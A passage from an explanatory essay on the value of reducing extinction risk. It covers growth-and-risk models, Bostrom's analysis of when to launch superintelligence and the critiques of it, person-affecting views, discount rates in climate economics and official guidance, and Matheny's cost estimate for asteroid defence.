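This could be large, but unlike the benefit of preventing extinction, it does not grow with the length of the future. If progress itself causes extinction, for instance through an invention that reliably kills everyone, extinction also comes a year earlier. Humanity then loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs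 sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

This simple version leaves out any danger that humanity would avoid by spending less time in its present condition. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have studied that possibility in a series of models. In the first model, from 2020, society divides its resources between consumption and safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution in growing economies.

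Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth would initially increase the risk but improve humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short period of stagnation could do great harm. In the model, it may also be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe if the danger increases steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the link between consumption and danger. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, and without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, part of a detailed review with comments from Trammell, also advises readers not to let the 2020 paper change their views much.

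Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, added a reason why faster progress can reduce risk, one that does not depend on richer people buying more safety. Faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If the yearly risk depends only on which technologies exist, going through every level twice as fast halves *X*, the sum of the risks in all future years. When each yearly risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is about *e*^(−*X*). If *X* is 0.2, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving, and halving *X* raises it to 90%. If progress stops while some risk remains, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

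The conclusion requires that risk eventually falls towards zero as technology advances. If every new level of technology is as dangerous as the last, *X* is infinite at any steady pace, and faster progress only changes when the catastrophe happens.

A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 model, raised a different problem. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk in the model would stay constant. The reader expected the risk to drop close to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. The model also implies that a sudden leap to the end of growth would involve almost no risk, which the reader found equally hard to believe. The reader was too optimistic about stagnation, because nuclear weapons would still exist, but was right that inventing things can itself be dangerous.

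The newest version of the model includes this danger. It separates state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from experiments with new ones. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, explains how they interact. If faster progress only brings the same experiments forward, their total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk from experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace, faster progress increases their total risk. In that case there can be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

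As an example with invented numbers, suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous period that would take 100 years at the present pace. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year. Experiments carry a risk of 0.02% a year at the present pace, and this annual risk quadruples each time the pace doubles.

| Pace of progress | Years of danger | Sum of yearly risks from existing technology | Sum of yearly risks from experiments | Chance of catastrophe |
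|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 200 | 20% | 1% | 18.9% |
| Present pace | 100 | 10% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 5% | 4% | 8.6% |
| Five times as fast | 20 | 2% | 10% | 11.3% |
| Ten times as fast | 10 | 1% | 20% | 18.9% |

The safest pace here is a little over twice the present one. But if existing technology carried a risk of only 0.01% a year, the safest pace would be about 70% of the present one, and humanity should slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Whether the world is now below it depends on how the two kinds of risk compare, and nobody has measured either well.

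Artificial intelligence makes the comparison harder because it could sharply increase both growth and risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine scenarios ranging from human extinction to great abundance, and find that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify large investments in AI safety.

People can also choose to speed up some kinds of progress rather than all of it, which Ord calls differential progress in the essay for Forethought. If advancing everything at once would be harmful but advancing some things would help, then advancing the rest must be even more harmful. He suggests it may be best to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay some technological, scientific and economic progress.

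## What follows if only present people count?

Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters far more than speed depends on the total view, because most of the loss from extinction consists of lives that never begin. Near the end of *Astronomical Waste*, he considered utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who hold that their obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. What they should do depends on whether anyone now alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space.

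If nobody alive in 2003 lives beyond a normal lifespan, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive then, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom thought this problem roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that people should work on whichever problem they are best placed to help with.

Bostrom's later estimate for the total view is that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. If only the six billion present people count, the same reduction saves an average of 60 lives.

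If some people now alive might share in the settlement of space, they have much more to lose from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable to justify putting the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. He was less sure how much a person could gain from vast resources, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why extra years or abilities must quickly lose their value. If they don't, even a 1% chance of such a life could have astronomical value.

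This makes extinction much worse for present people, but it also makes ordinary death much worse. Someone who dies of old age just before a cure for ageing loses as much as someone who dies in a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If the survivors would all go on to enjoy the benefits, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of little more than a year, compared with 10 million years on the total view.

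### What does it cost to save a year of life?

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the benefit to people who live ordinary lifespans. The main inputs were:

- **Years at stake.** There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Extinction would cost each of them 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total.
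- **Risk.** The chance of extinction is 1% over the century, or about 0.01% each year.
- **Effect of spending.** Spending $1 billion in a year reduces that year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

Multiplying these figures gives about 247,000 years of life for $1 billion, or $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges for the inputs and got an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with estimates from $1,500 to $26,000. Averaging over ranges raises the figure because the cost is very high in cases where the money achieves little. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is worse value than the best global health programmes but better value than additional healthcare spending in rich countries.

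The main uncertainty is how much risk the money removes, which is a factual question that a moral theory cannot settle. A reader who commented on the estimate assumed a 10% chance that artificial intelligence kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of safety research would reduce this risk by a hundredth. On those assumptions, saving a life costs $125, compared with at least $3,000 for a leading malaria charity. The single figures listed above give about $130,000 per life, roughly a thousand times as much. A factor of ten comes from the reader's higher estimate of the risk. The other factor of a hundred comes from assuming that one payment lowers the risk for the whole period, whereas Lewis's $1 billion lowers it for only one year.

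The estimate also leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Another reader pointed out that many measures against extinction would also prevent these disasters, which are much more likely than extinction. On a person-affecting view, killing 99% of people is almost as bad as killing everyone, so this extra benefit could be larger than the one Lewis counted. Someone with this view therefore also has little reason to single out extinction, as Parfit did.

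### Would present people gain from superintelligence?

Lewis mentioned, but did not count, the possibility that survivors might live extremely long and happy lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines that possibility. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and Bostrom assumes that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what its makers intended. It might also kill everyone. The paper considers only what would be best for people who already exist, and postpones the analysis that counts everyone who might live later.

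Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

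(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the launch increases life expectancy if the chance of survival, 1 − *x*, is greater than 2.9%, so *x* must be below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy to 60, the risk would have to be below 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that launching now is better than waiting until the technology is safer. Binder (2021) had already studied that choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

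In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the added safety is worth more than the life lost to deaths in the meantime. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*risk at launch* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, or 1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. The best time to launch is then a little over nine years from the start, when launching still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

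The table shows how other assumptions change the best delay when safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The first row follows from the formula, and the others come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
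| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each additional year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay in the second row because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain, while the years they would lose by dying soon keep most of their value. It can shorten the delay if life after the launch is much better, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

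The last row uses concave utility. Bostrom takes a typical estimate from health economics, on which the value of a lifetime grows in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling its length makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. This is a modest correction. Without discounting, someone with these preferences would still accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the rest of their life, a bet most people would probably refuse.

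The best delay can be longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. With all four assumptions and an initial risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once if the research achieves nothing. The best delay is 4.4 years if research reduces the risk by 1% a year, 8.4 years at 10%, and 1.6 years at 90%. A long wait isn't worthwhile when research is very slow, because the risk barely falls, or when it is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone.

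The model overstates how many people would die during short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, but the actual death rate is about a third of that because most people alive today are not yet old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a best risk at launch of about 6% in the example above, down from 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction is smaller for longer delays.

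In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system fully. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving research into secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He does not recommend a particular policy.

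### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause." He argues that it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as the mere result of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, since a catastrophe might come before the other half appears.

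Bostrom stated the restriction openly, and he had published the case for future generations years earlier. The argument for speed was not new either. Besides the 2003 passage, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, notes that a person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die. Häggström's complaint is stronger against the wording of the surgery analogy. The paper's conclusion begins by repeating the restriction, but then says in general terms that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A reader who remembers only the analogy could easily forget that it leaves out future generations.

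Häggström and several readers on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that existing people care not only about the length and quality of their own lives, but also about their children being happy and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for children, which favours waiting, and concern for parents, which favours haste. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had postponed. But if it is good for existing people to get what they care about, leaving out this wish makes the analysis incomplete even as an account of what is good for them.

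Even a modest concern for the future changes the result considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with an initial risk of 50%, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Another objection, raised by a reader, concerns how the model treats risk. A 97% chance that everyone dies has the same effect on life expectancy as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second option, and the reader thought the first was, if anything, worse, because there might be nobody left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader replied that the later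 models have the same problem at lower levels of risk.

Readers also complained that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. It includes a scenario in which medicine sharply reduces the death rate before superintelligence arrives, but does not estimate how likely this is. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer.

Häggström's last objection is that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes the paper for not mentioning consent. When a LessWrong reader complained that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström, because most people, unlike surgical patients,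 could not refuse a launch that might kill them. Their reasons to accept it would also differ because, as Bostrom notes, old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who risk less by waiting.

Bostrom told his critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament," in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each theory more or less influence over decisions depending on how plausible it is.

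### Should "extra" people count for less?

Beckstead discussed these views at length in 2013 because, if they were right, they could undermine his case for the far future. He described them as views on which the interests of "extra" people count for less or not at all. Philosophers disagree about who is extra:

- **Presentism:** everyone who does not exist yet.
- **Actualism:** everyone who will never actually exist.
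- **Necessitarianism:** everyone whose existence depends on the choice in question.
- **Comparativism:** everyone who exists in one of the two outcomes under comparison but not in the other.

The main theoretical argument for such views has two premises. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, because a person who never existed would not be there to be worse off. Together they imply that adding a happy person to the world does not make it better.

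Beckstead objected that the same premises imply that creating a child whose whole life is unrelieved suffering is no worse than not creating the child, which almost everyone rejects. Many people therefore prefer an asymmetric view, on which extra people count if their lives are bad but not if they are good. One defence of this view is that creating a miserable child produces a victim, whereas not creating a happy child does not. Beckstead answered that a happy child would be a beneficiary, and he saw no reason to count complaints but ignore benefits.

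Person-affecting views do better in an example about a philanthropist who can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else in a good life. If all these benefits count equally, paying the couples seems better. Beckstead admitted that this conclusion is hard to believe, and that views which count everyone equally have trouble avoiding it.

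He thought the asymmetric view had worse problems. Suppose a woman can have a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. On this view, the good outcome counts for nothing and the bad one counts against having the child, so she should prefer a child whose life is certain to be neither good nor bad overall. The view also implies that if nearly everyone in the future would have an excellent life but a few would suffer from a terrible disease, it would be better if nobody lived.

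In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen discusses how someone who accepts the asymmetry could still argue that the long-run future matters overwhelmingly. If it matters because of the number of bad lives it might contain, human survival need not be good, and the priority could be to prevent suffering rather than extinction.

*Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) raises a further difficulty for necessitarianism. Almost any action soon changes which people are born, because small disturbances affect who conceives a child and when. A view that counts only people who will exist whatever we do therefore counts almost nobody in later generations. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. Its victims seem to matter, but planting it could easily change who they are, in which case they would all be extra people and necessitarianism would not count them.

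In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson presents a series of results showing that anyone who rejects the importance of the long-term future on moral grounds alone, even if people could do a great deal to improve it, must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He suspects that these are worse than the drawbacks of accepting its importance, and thinks it more promising to dispute the facts.

One compromise is to count extra people but give them less weight. Beckstead argued that no single weight works well. Suppose two medical programmes each prevent 1,000 disabilities. One treats women who are already pregnant. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. The programmes seem equally good, but giving extra people any less than full weight makes the first one better. If they count for less than half, treating pregnant women is better even if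 it prevents only half as many disabilities. But a high weight loses most of the advantage that discounting extra people has in the example of the blind people.

Beckstead added that giving future lives less weight than present ones would not undermine his conclusion unless the weight were extremely small. If future lives count for only 1% as much as present ones, the 10 quadrillion lives in Bostrom's estimate would count as much as 100 trillion present lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million people.

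He also expected any better theory to imply that extinction would be a great loss. As evidence, he gave a case in which everyone freely decides to have no children, which he considered bad even though nobody is worse off. This is a good reason to doubt that only present people matter, but it doesn't show that the loss grows with the number of people who might have lived.

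## Can a discount rate put a value on human extinction?

Discounting seems to offer a compromise between counting only present people and counting everyone equally. Economists use it to evaluate dams and climate policies. It could also put a finite value on the loss of the whole human future, so that a government could compare that loss with others.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually start from a formula that bears the name of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the theory behind it in 1928:

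*r* = δ + η*g*

- ***r*** is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use.
- **δ** is pure time preference, the discount on later well-being itself.
- ***g*** is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- **η** measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

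If δ is 1%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $52,000 today. Without pure time preference (δ = 0), the rate is 2%, and the same damage counts as about $138,000.

The growth term is a reason to discount dollars, not lives. At 2% growth, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are, so an extra dollar will do little for them, but it doesn't follow that their lives will be worth a seventh of ours. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in her survey of the debate that the standard model depends on several simplifying assumptions. The most important one for extinction is that somebody will be alive at both of the dates at which the formula compares extra consumption. That leaves only δ as a reason to discount the loss of future lives themselves.

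### How much of the future is left?

If people receive the same benefit every year forever, and an analyst discounts it at a constant rate *r*, the total is

1 ÷ (1 + *r*) + 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)³ + … = 1 ÷ *r*

At a discount rate of 1%, an endless future is therefore worth only 100 times the annual benefit. The table also gives the value of everything after the first 1,000 years.

| Discount rate | The whole future counts as | Everything after 1,000 years counts as |
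|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | about 370 years |
| 1% | 100 years | less than 2 days |
| 3.5% | 29 years | a millionth of a second |
| 5% | 20 years | less than a trillionth of a second |

With a constant population of 7.6 billion, humanity's whole future is worth 760 billion years of life at a discount rate of 1% and 217 billion at 3.5%. Lewis estimated that people now alive have 247 billion years of life left, without discounting. Discounting life-years at 3.5% therefore values humanity's whole future at less than the undiscounted years those people have left.

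Posner used the same arithmetic in 2004 to explain his doubts about discounting catastrophes. At a rate of 4%, the whole future counts as much as 25 undiscounted years, as if we cared about the next generation as much as ourselves and about nobody after that. At 1%, it is as if we cared equally about everyone living in the next century and about nobody after that. Posner thought that even 1% might be too high, because most people care somewhat whether civilization survives in later centuries. He pointed out that we are glad the Romans did not exterminate the human race when their empire was failing.

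Expressing a discount rate as a time horizon makes the choice of rate easier to judge, but the right horizon still depends on whether there is any good reason for pure time preference.

### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey himself thought it indefensible to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued this at length in 1992. *Against the Social Discount Rate* asks the reader to imagine turning 21 and learning that they will die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At any ordinary discount rate, her dessert was worth far more than the reader's life. Parfit had pointed out in 1984 that at a rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

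An advocate of discounting could reply that such cases only show the rate should be lower. Cowen and Parfit therefore argued that each reason people give for discounting concerns something other than time. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but that is a reason to give less weight to any unreliable prediction, including one about next year. Later people may also be richer, which would justify giving less weight to benefits for them only if we did the same for rich people alive now. If later people are poorer, the same reasoning favours giving their gains more weight.

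One reason for discounting, partiality, is harder to dismiss. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and a similar preference for nearer generations would look much like pure time preference. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen notes that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, and suggests they may have reached this agreement by neglecting such personal reasons.

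Parfit had two objections to basing a discount rate on our special concern for people close to us. Such concern may justify giving extra benefits to one's own family, but not inflicting grave harm on other people. The weight we give to people must also stop falling at some point, because we owe something even to strangers and should not care less about our own distant descendants than about them. Under a constant discount rate of 1%, the value of a life falls to about one twenty-thousandth after 1,000 years and keeps falling. If the weight has a floor, the extinction argument still stands unless that floor is extremely low. Beckstead argued the same about any reduced weight for future lives.

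### Discounting for the chance that nobody will be there

Future people may never exist, so an impartial person who goes by expected value has a reason to give their well-being less weight. In 2005 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed replacing discounting entirely with an adjustment for this uncertainty. He would multiply the full value of a benefit in a given year by the probability that humanity survives until then. This probability falls over time, much as a discount factor does, because each year adds to the risk. Ng expected it to fall by less than 0.1% a year.

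An earlier version of the argument, Ng's *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization* (2002), defends its implication that people in the extremely distant future have almost no influence on decisions now. Ng's example is a date a trillion to the power of a trillion centuries away. There is almost no chance that anyone will be alive then, so giving their welfare almost no weight is not biased against them.

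The *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, applied a similar principle. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds and set δ at 0.1% a year only to allow for the possibility that humanity would not survive. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of extinction within a century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Stern assumed the 0.1% figure because the model needed one, but others have since cited it as a measurement of the risk. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, reported that Stern had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and said that if this was correct, a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. After critics objected, the group published a correction.

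Matheny used the same arithmetic in 2007 to show that ordinary discount rates far exceed any plausible allowance for extinction. Even a 50% chance of extinction by 2100 implies a risk of only about 0.75% a year. A rate of 3% or 5% on future lives must therefore reflect, in large part, pure time preference or something else that has little to do with whether those people will exist.

This is a sound objection to high rates, but a constant risk of extinction still keeps humanity's expected future short. At a risk of 0.75% a year, humanity can expect to last about 133 years. At Stern's 0.1%, it can expect to last 1,000 years and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

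Even a modest chance that the risk is far lower makes the expected future much longer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1% forever and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The average risk is about 0.09% a year, which would suggest a future of 1,100 years. But the expected length is

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years

Nearly all of this comes from the less likely possibility, which Stern's single fixed rate leaves out. Leaving it out barely affects estimates of damage in the next century or two, but it greatly changes the estimated value of survival.

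Treating the risk as a fixed discount rate also ignores the possibility that people may be able to change it. A policy that permanently halves a yearly risk of 0.1% doubles humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. An analyst who takes the 0.1% as given will miss this benefit. Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, complained that the debate over climate change had concentrated on trading present consumption against future consumption, where the discount rate is decisive, and had largely neglected preventing catastrophes that threaten the species.

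### Should the rate come from the market?

Stern's low discount rate led him to recommend much faster cuts in emissions than most economists favoured. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, objected to Stern's assumptions. He argued that the case for extreme immediate action depends on combining almost no time discounting with a particular choice of η, and that it fails under assumptions that match actual interest rates and savings (Nordhaus 2007).

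Nordhaus illustrated the problem with a hypothetical "wrinkle" in the climate system that would make consumption 0.1% lower in every year from 2200 on. On Stern's assumptions, the world should give up to 56% of one year's consumption to prevent it. This is hard to accept, because if consumption grows by 1.3% a year, as Stern assumed, the people who would suffer the loss would be about 12 times as rich as we are.

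The 56% falls to about 0.4% if pure time preference (δ) is 1.5% a year, the rate Nordhaus used in his own model at the time. It also falls to about 0.5% if δ stays at 0.1% and η rises from 1 to 2, because the losses of very rich people then count for much less. Someone can therefore refuse to pay to remove the wrinkle without discounting anybody's well-being. Raising η does not make extinction less important, because the harm of extinction is not a small loss of income for rich people.

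Market rates are also poor evidence of how much people value later generations. They reflect what savers want for their retirement or their children and how much firms can earn from new investment, rather than anyone's view on whether there should be people in the year 5000.

A better argument for discounting future lives is based on opportunity cost. Suppose saving a life costs $1 million, now or later, and investments earn 5% a year after inflation. A government could save one person today, or it could invest the money for 50 years and save 11. If lives at both dates count equally, it should wait, and after 50 years it will have the same reason to wait again. Discounting future lives at 5% removes that reason.

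Matheny did not accept this as a reason to discount lives. The argument shows that money now can buy more than the same amount later, so an analyst should discount the money. It does not show that the 11 people matter less than the one. If investing would save more people, it is the better choice, and an analyst who discounts their lives hides that advantage. Cowen and Parfit had made a similar point about benefits that nobody can reinvest to get more later, such as the pleasure of walking in beautiful countryside.

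The incentive to postpone spending is also weaker for extinction than for most other causes. A fund to protect humanity is useless if humanity dies out before anyone spends it, and preventing an early catastrophe protects every later year as well. Waiting can still be right, for example if better technology will soon make protection much cheaper. That is a practical question about when to spend. Matheny answered the ethical question separately, but he also calculated his results at several discount rates for readers who disagreed with his answer.

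### Averaging over disagreement

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, surveyed more than 2,000 economists and in 2001 proposed a way to combine their differing opinions on the discount rate. His method, which he called gamma discounting, averages the weights that each rate gives to a future benefit, rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose half of the experts favour a discount rate of 1% and the other half 7%. For a benefit next year, the combined rate is close to the average of 4%. A benefit 100 years away gets 37% of its full weight at the 1% rate and less than 0.1% at the 7% rate. The average weight is about 18%, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. For a benefit 400 years away, the corresponding constant rate is below 1.2%. As *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains, people with high rates have almost no stake in the distant future, so the method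 increasingly follows those with low rates.

A declining rate gives later generations much less weight than it appears to. In this example the whole future is worth the average of 1 ÷ *r* for the two groups, or 57 years. The value becomes far larger if even a few experts favour a rate of zero. If 1% do, and the future would last a billion years, their opinion alone makes it worth 10 million years, and the opinions of the other 99% hardly affect the total.

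This supports the extinction argument if one accepts the averaging. But the method is most natural when people are unsure about a fact, such as interest rates in 2200. Disagreement about pure time preference is largely moral. Someone convinced that later well-being matters less has no obvious reason to let a small minority with the opposite view almost entirely determine the result.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

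Weitzman later argued that economists were paying too much attention to the discount rate. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a small and poorly understood chance of disaster can matter more. He called his main result the dismal theorem. It works as follows:

1. Nobody knows how large the shocks to future consumption might be, and past data contain few or no extreme cases.
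2. Allowing for this ignorance gives the probability distribution a "fat tail." Worse disasters are less likely, but their probability falls slowly.
3. As consumption falls towards zero, an extra unit becomes more and more valuable, and its value rises faster than the probability falls.
4. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Any finite amount of additional data leaves it infinite.

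Climate change was Weitzman's main example. He used 22 published studies and a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases to estimate the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, though he called these figures wildly uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, so his estimates now look too high, but the theorem does not depend on them.

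An infinite value is no help to a government, so Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below some minimum at which people die. He derived the minimum from a quantity λ, which resembles what economists call the value of a statistical life. It measures how much consumption people would need in return for accepting a small risk of death. If η is 2, the minimum is

*share of present consumption* = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

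Studies of individual choices suggest that λ is roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, which puts the minimum at about 1% of the present level. An extra unit of consumption is then worth about 10,000 times as much in the worst case as it is today. Weitzman thought the right λ for civilization, or for life on Earth, was presumably much higher. If λ is 1,000, the minimum is about 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much.

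By comparison, 200 years of pure time preference at 1.5% divides the value of a benefit by about 20. A disagreement over λ can therefore matter more than the whole disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus. But λ is the very quantity that someone valuing extinction wants to find, and Weitzman had to supply it from outside the model. The figure of 100 comes from the risks people accept to their own lives, so it excludes the value of the generations that would never be born.

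In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. For instance, the expected loss is finite if the probability of disaster falls fast enough, or if there is a limit to how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. Weitzman had anticipated this type of reply, arguing that an economist can easily remove the infinity with a cut-off, but that the answer will then be a very large number that depends on where the cut-off is.

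Both points are reasonable, and the extinction argument does not need the infinity, since Bostrom and Matheny worked with large finite stakes.

### What official guidance assumes about catastrophe

The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, includes the risk of catastrophe in its discount rate. *A formula for success* (2020), by the British economics consultancy Oxera, gives the Green Book's version of the Ramsey formula as *r* = δ + *L* + μ*g*, where μ has the same role as η. The extra term *L* allows for events so devastating that they wipe out the returns from a project or change them unpredictably. The Treasury set δ at 0.5%, *L* at 1%, μ at 1 and growth (*g*) at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%.

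If *L* referred only to extinction, it would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. The Treasury also included major wars and natural disasters, most of which would leave many survivors. But the formula treats the danger as fixed, so an official who uses it to appraise a pandemic defence programme will discount the later benefits partly because of catastrophes like the one the programme is meant to prevent.

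The Green Book rate falls after 30 years, following a schedule that Oxera described in a 2002 report, and reaches 1% after 300 years. This makes little difference to the value of survival. If the annual benefit is constant, the whole future is worth about 31 years of undiscounted benefits under the declining schedule, compared with 29 at a constant 3.5%. Under the declining schedule, everything more than 300 years away is worth about seven weeks of benefits. For risks to life and health, the Treasury leaves out the growth term and starts from 1.5%.

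The American equivalent, Circular A-4, has no separate term for catastrophe. Under its 2003 edition, federal agencies must discount the effects of regulations at 3% and at 7%, two rates based on market returns, and may add a lower positive rate when later generations are affected. At 3%, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years of it, and at 7% about 14. A 2023 revision replaced these rates with one of 2% that declines in the long run, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn and the earlier text restored.

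## What did the first cost-effectiveness analysis of preventing extinction find?

In a 2007 paper in the journal Risk Analysis, Matheny estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by preventing human extinction. His example was a system for finding large asteroids and deflecting any that would hit the Earth. He estimated that it would cost $2.50 per life-year saved. In American health policy, analysts commonly treat $100,000 or more per life-year as acceptable.

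| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that an asteroid 10 km wide or larger hits the Earth this century | 1 in 1 million |
| Reduction in that chance if the system halves it | 1 in 2 million |
| People alive at any time | 10 billion |
| Years humanity would otherwise last | 1.6 million |
| Life-years at stake (10 billion × 1.6 million) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Life-years saved on average (1.6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2 million) | 8 billion |
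| Cost of the system | $20 billion |
| Cost per life-year ($20 billion ÷ 8 billion) | $2.50 |

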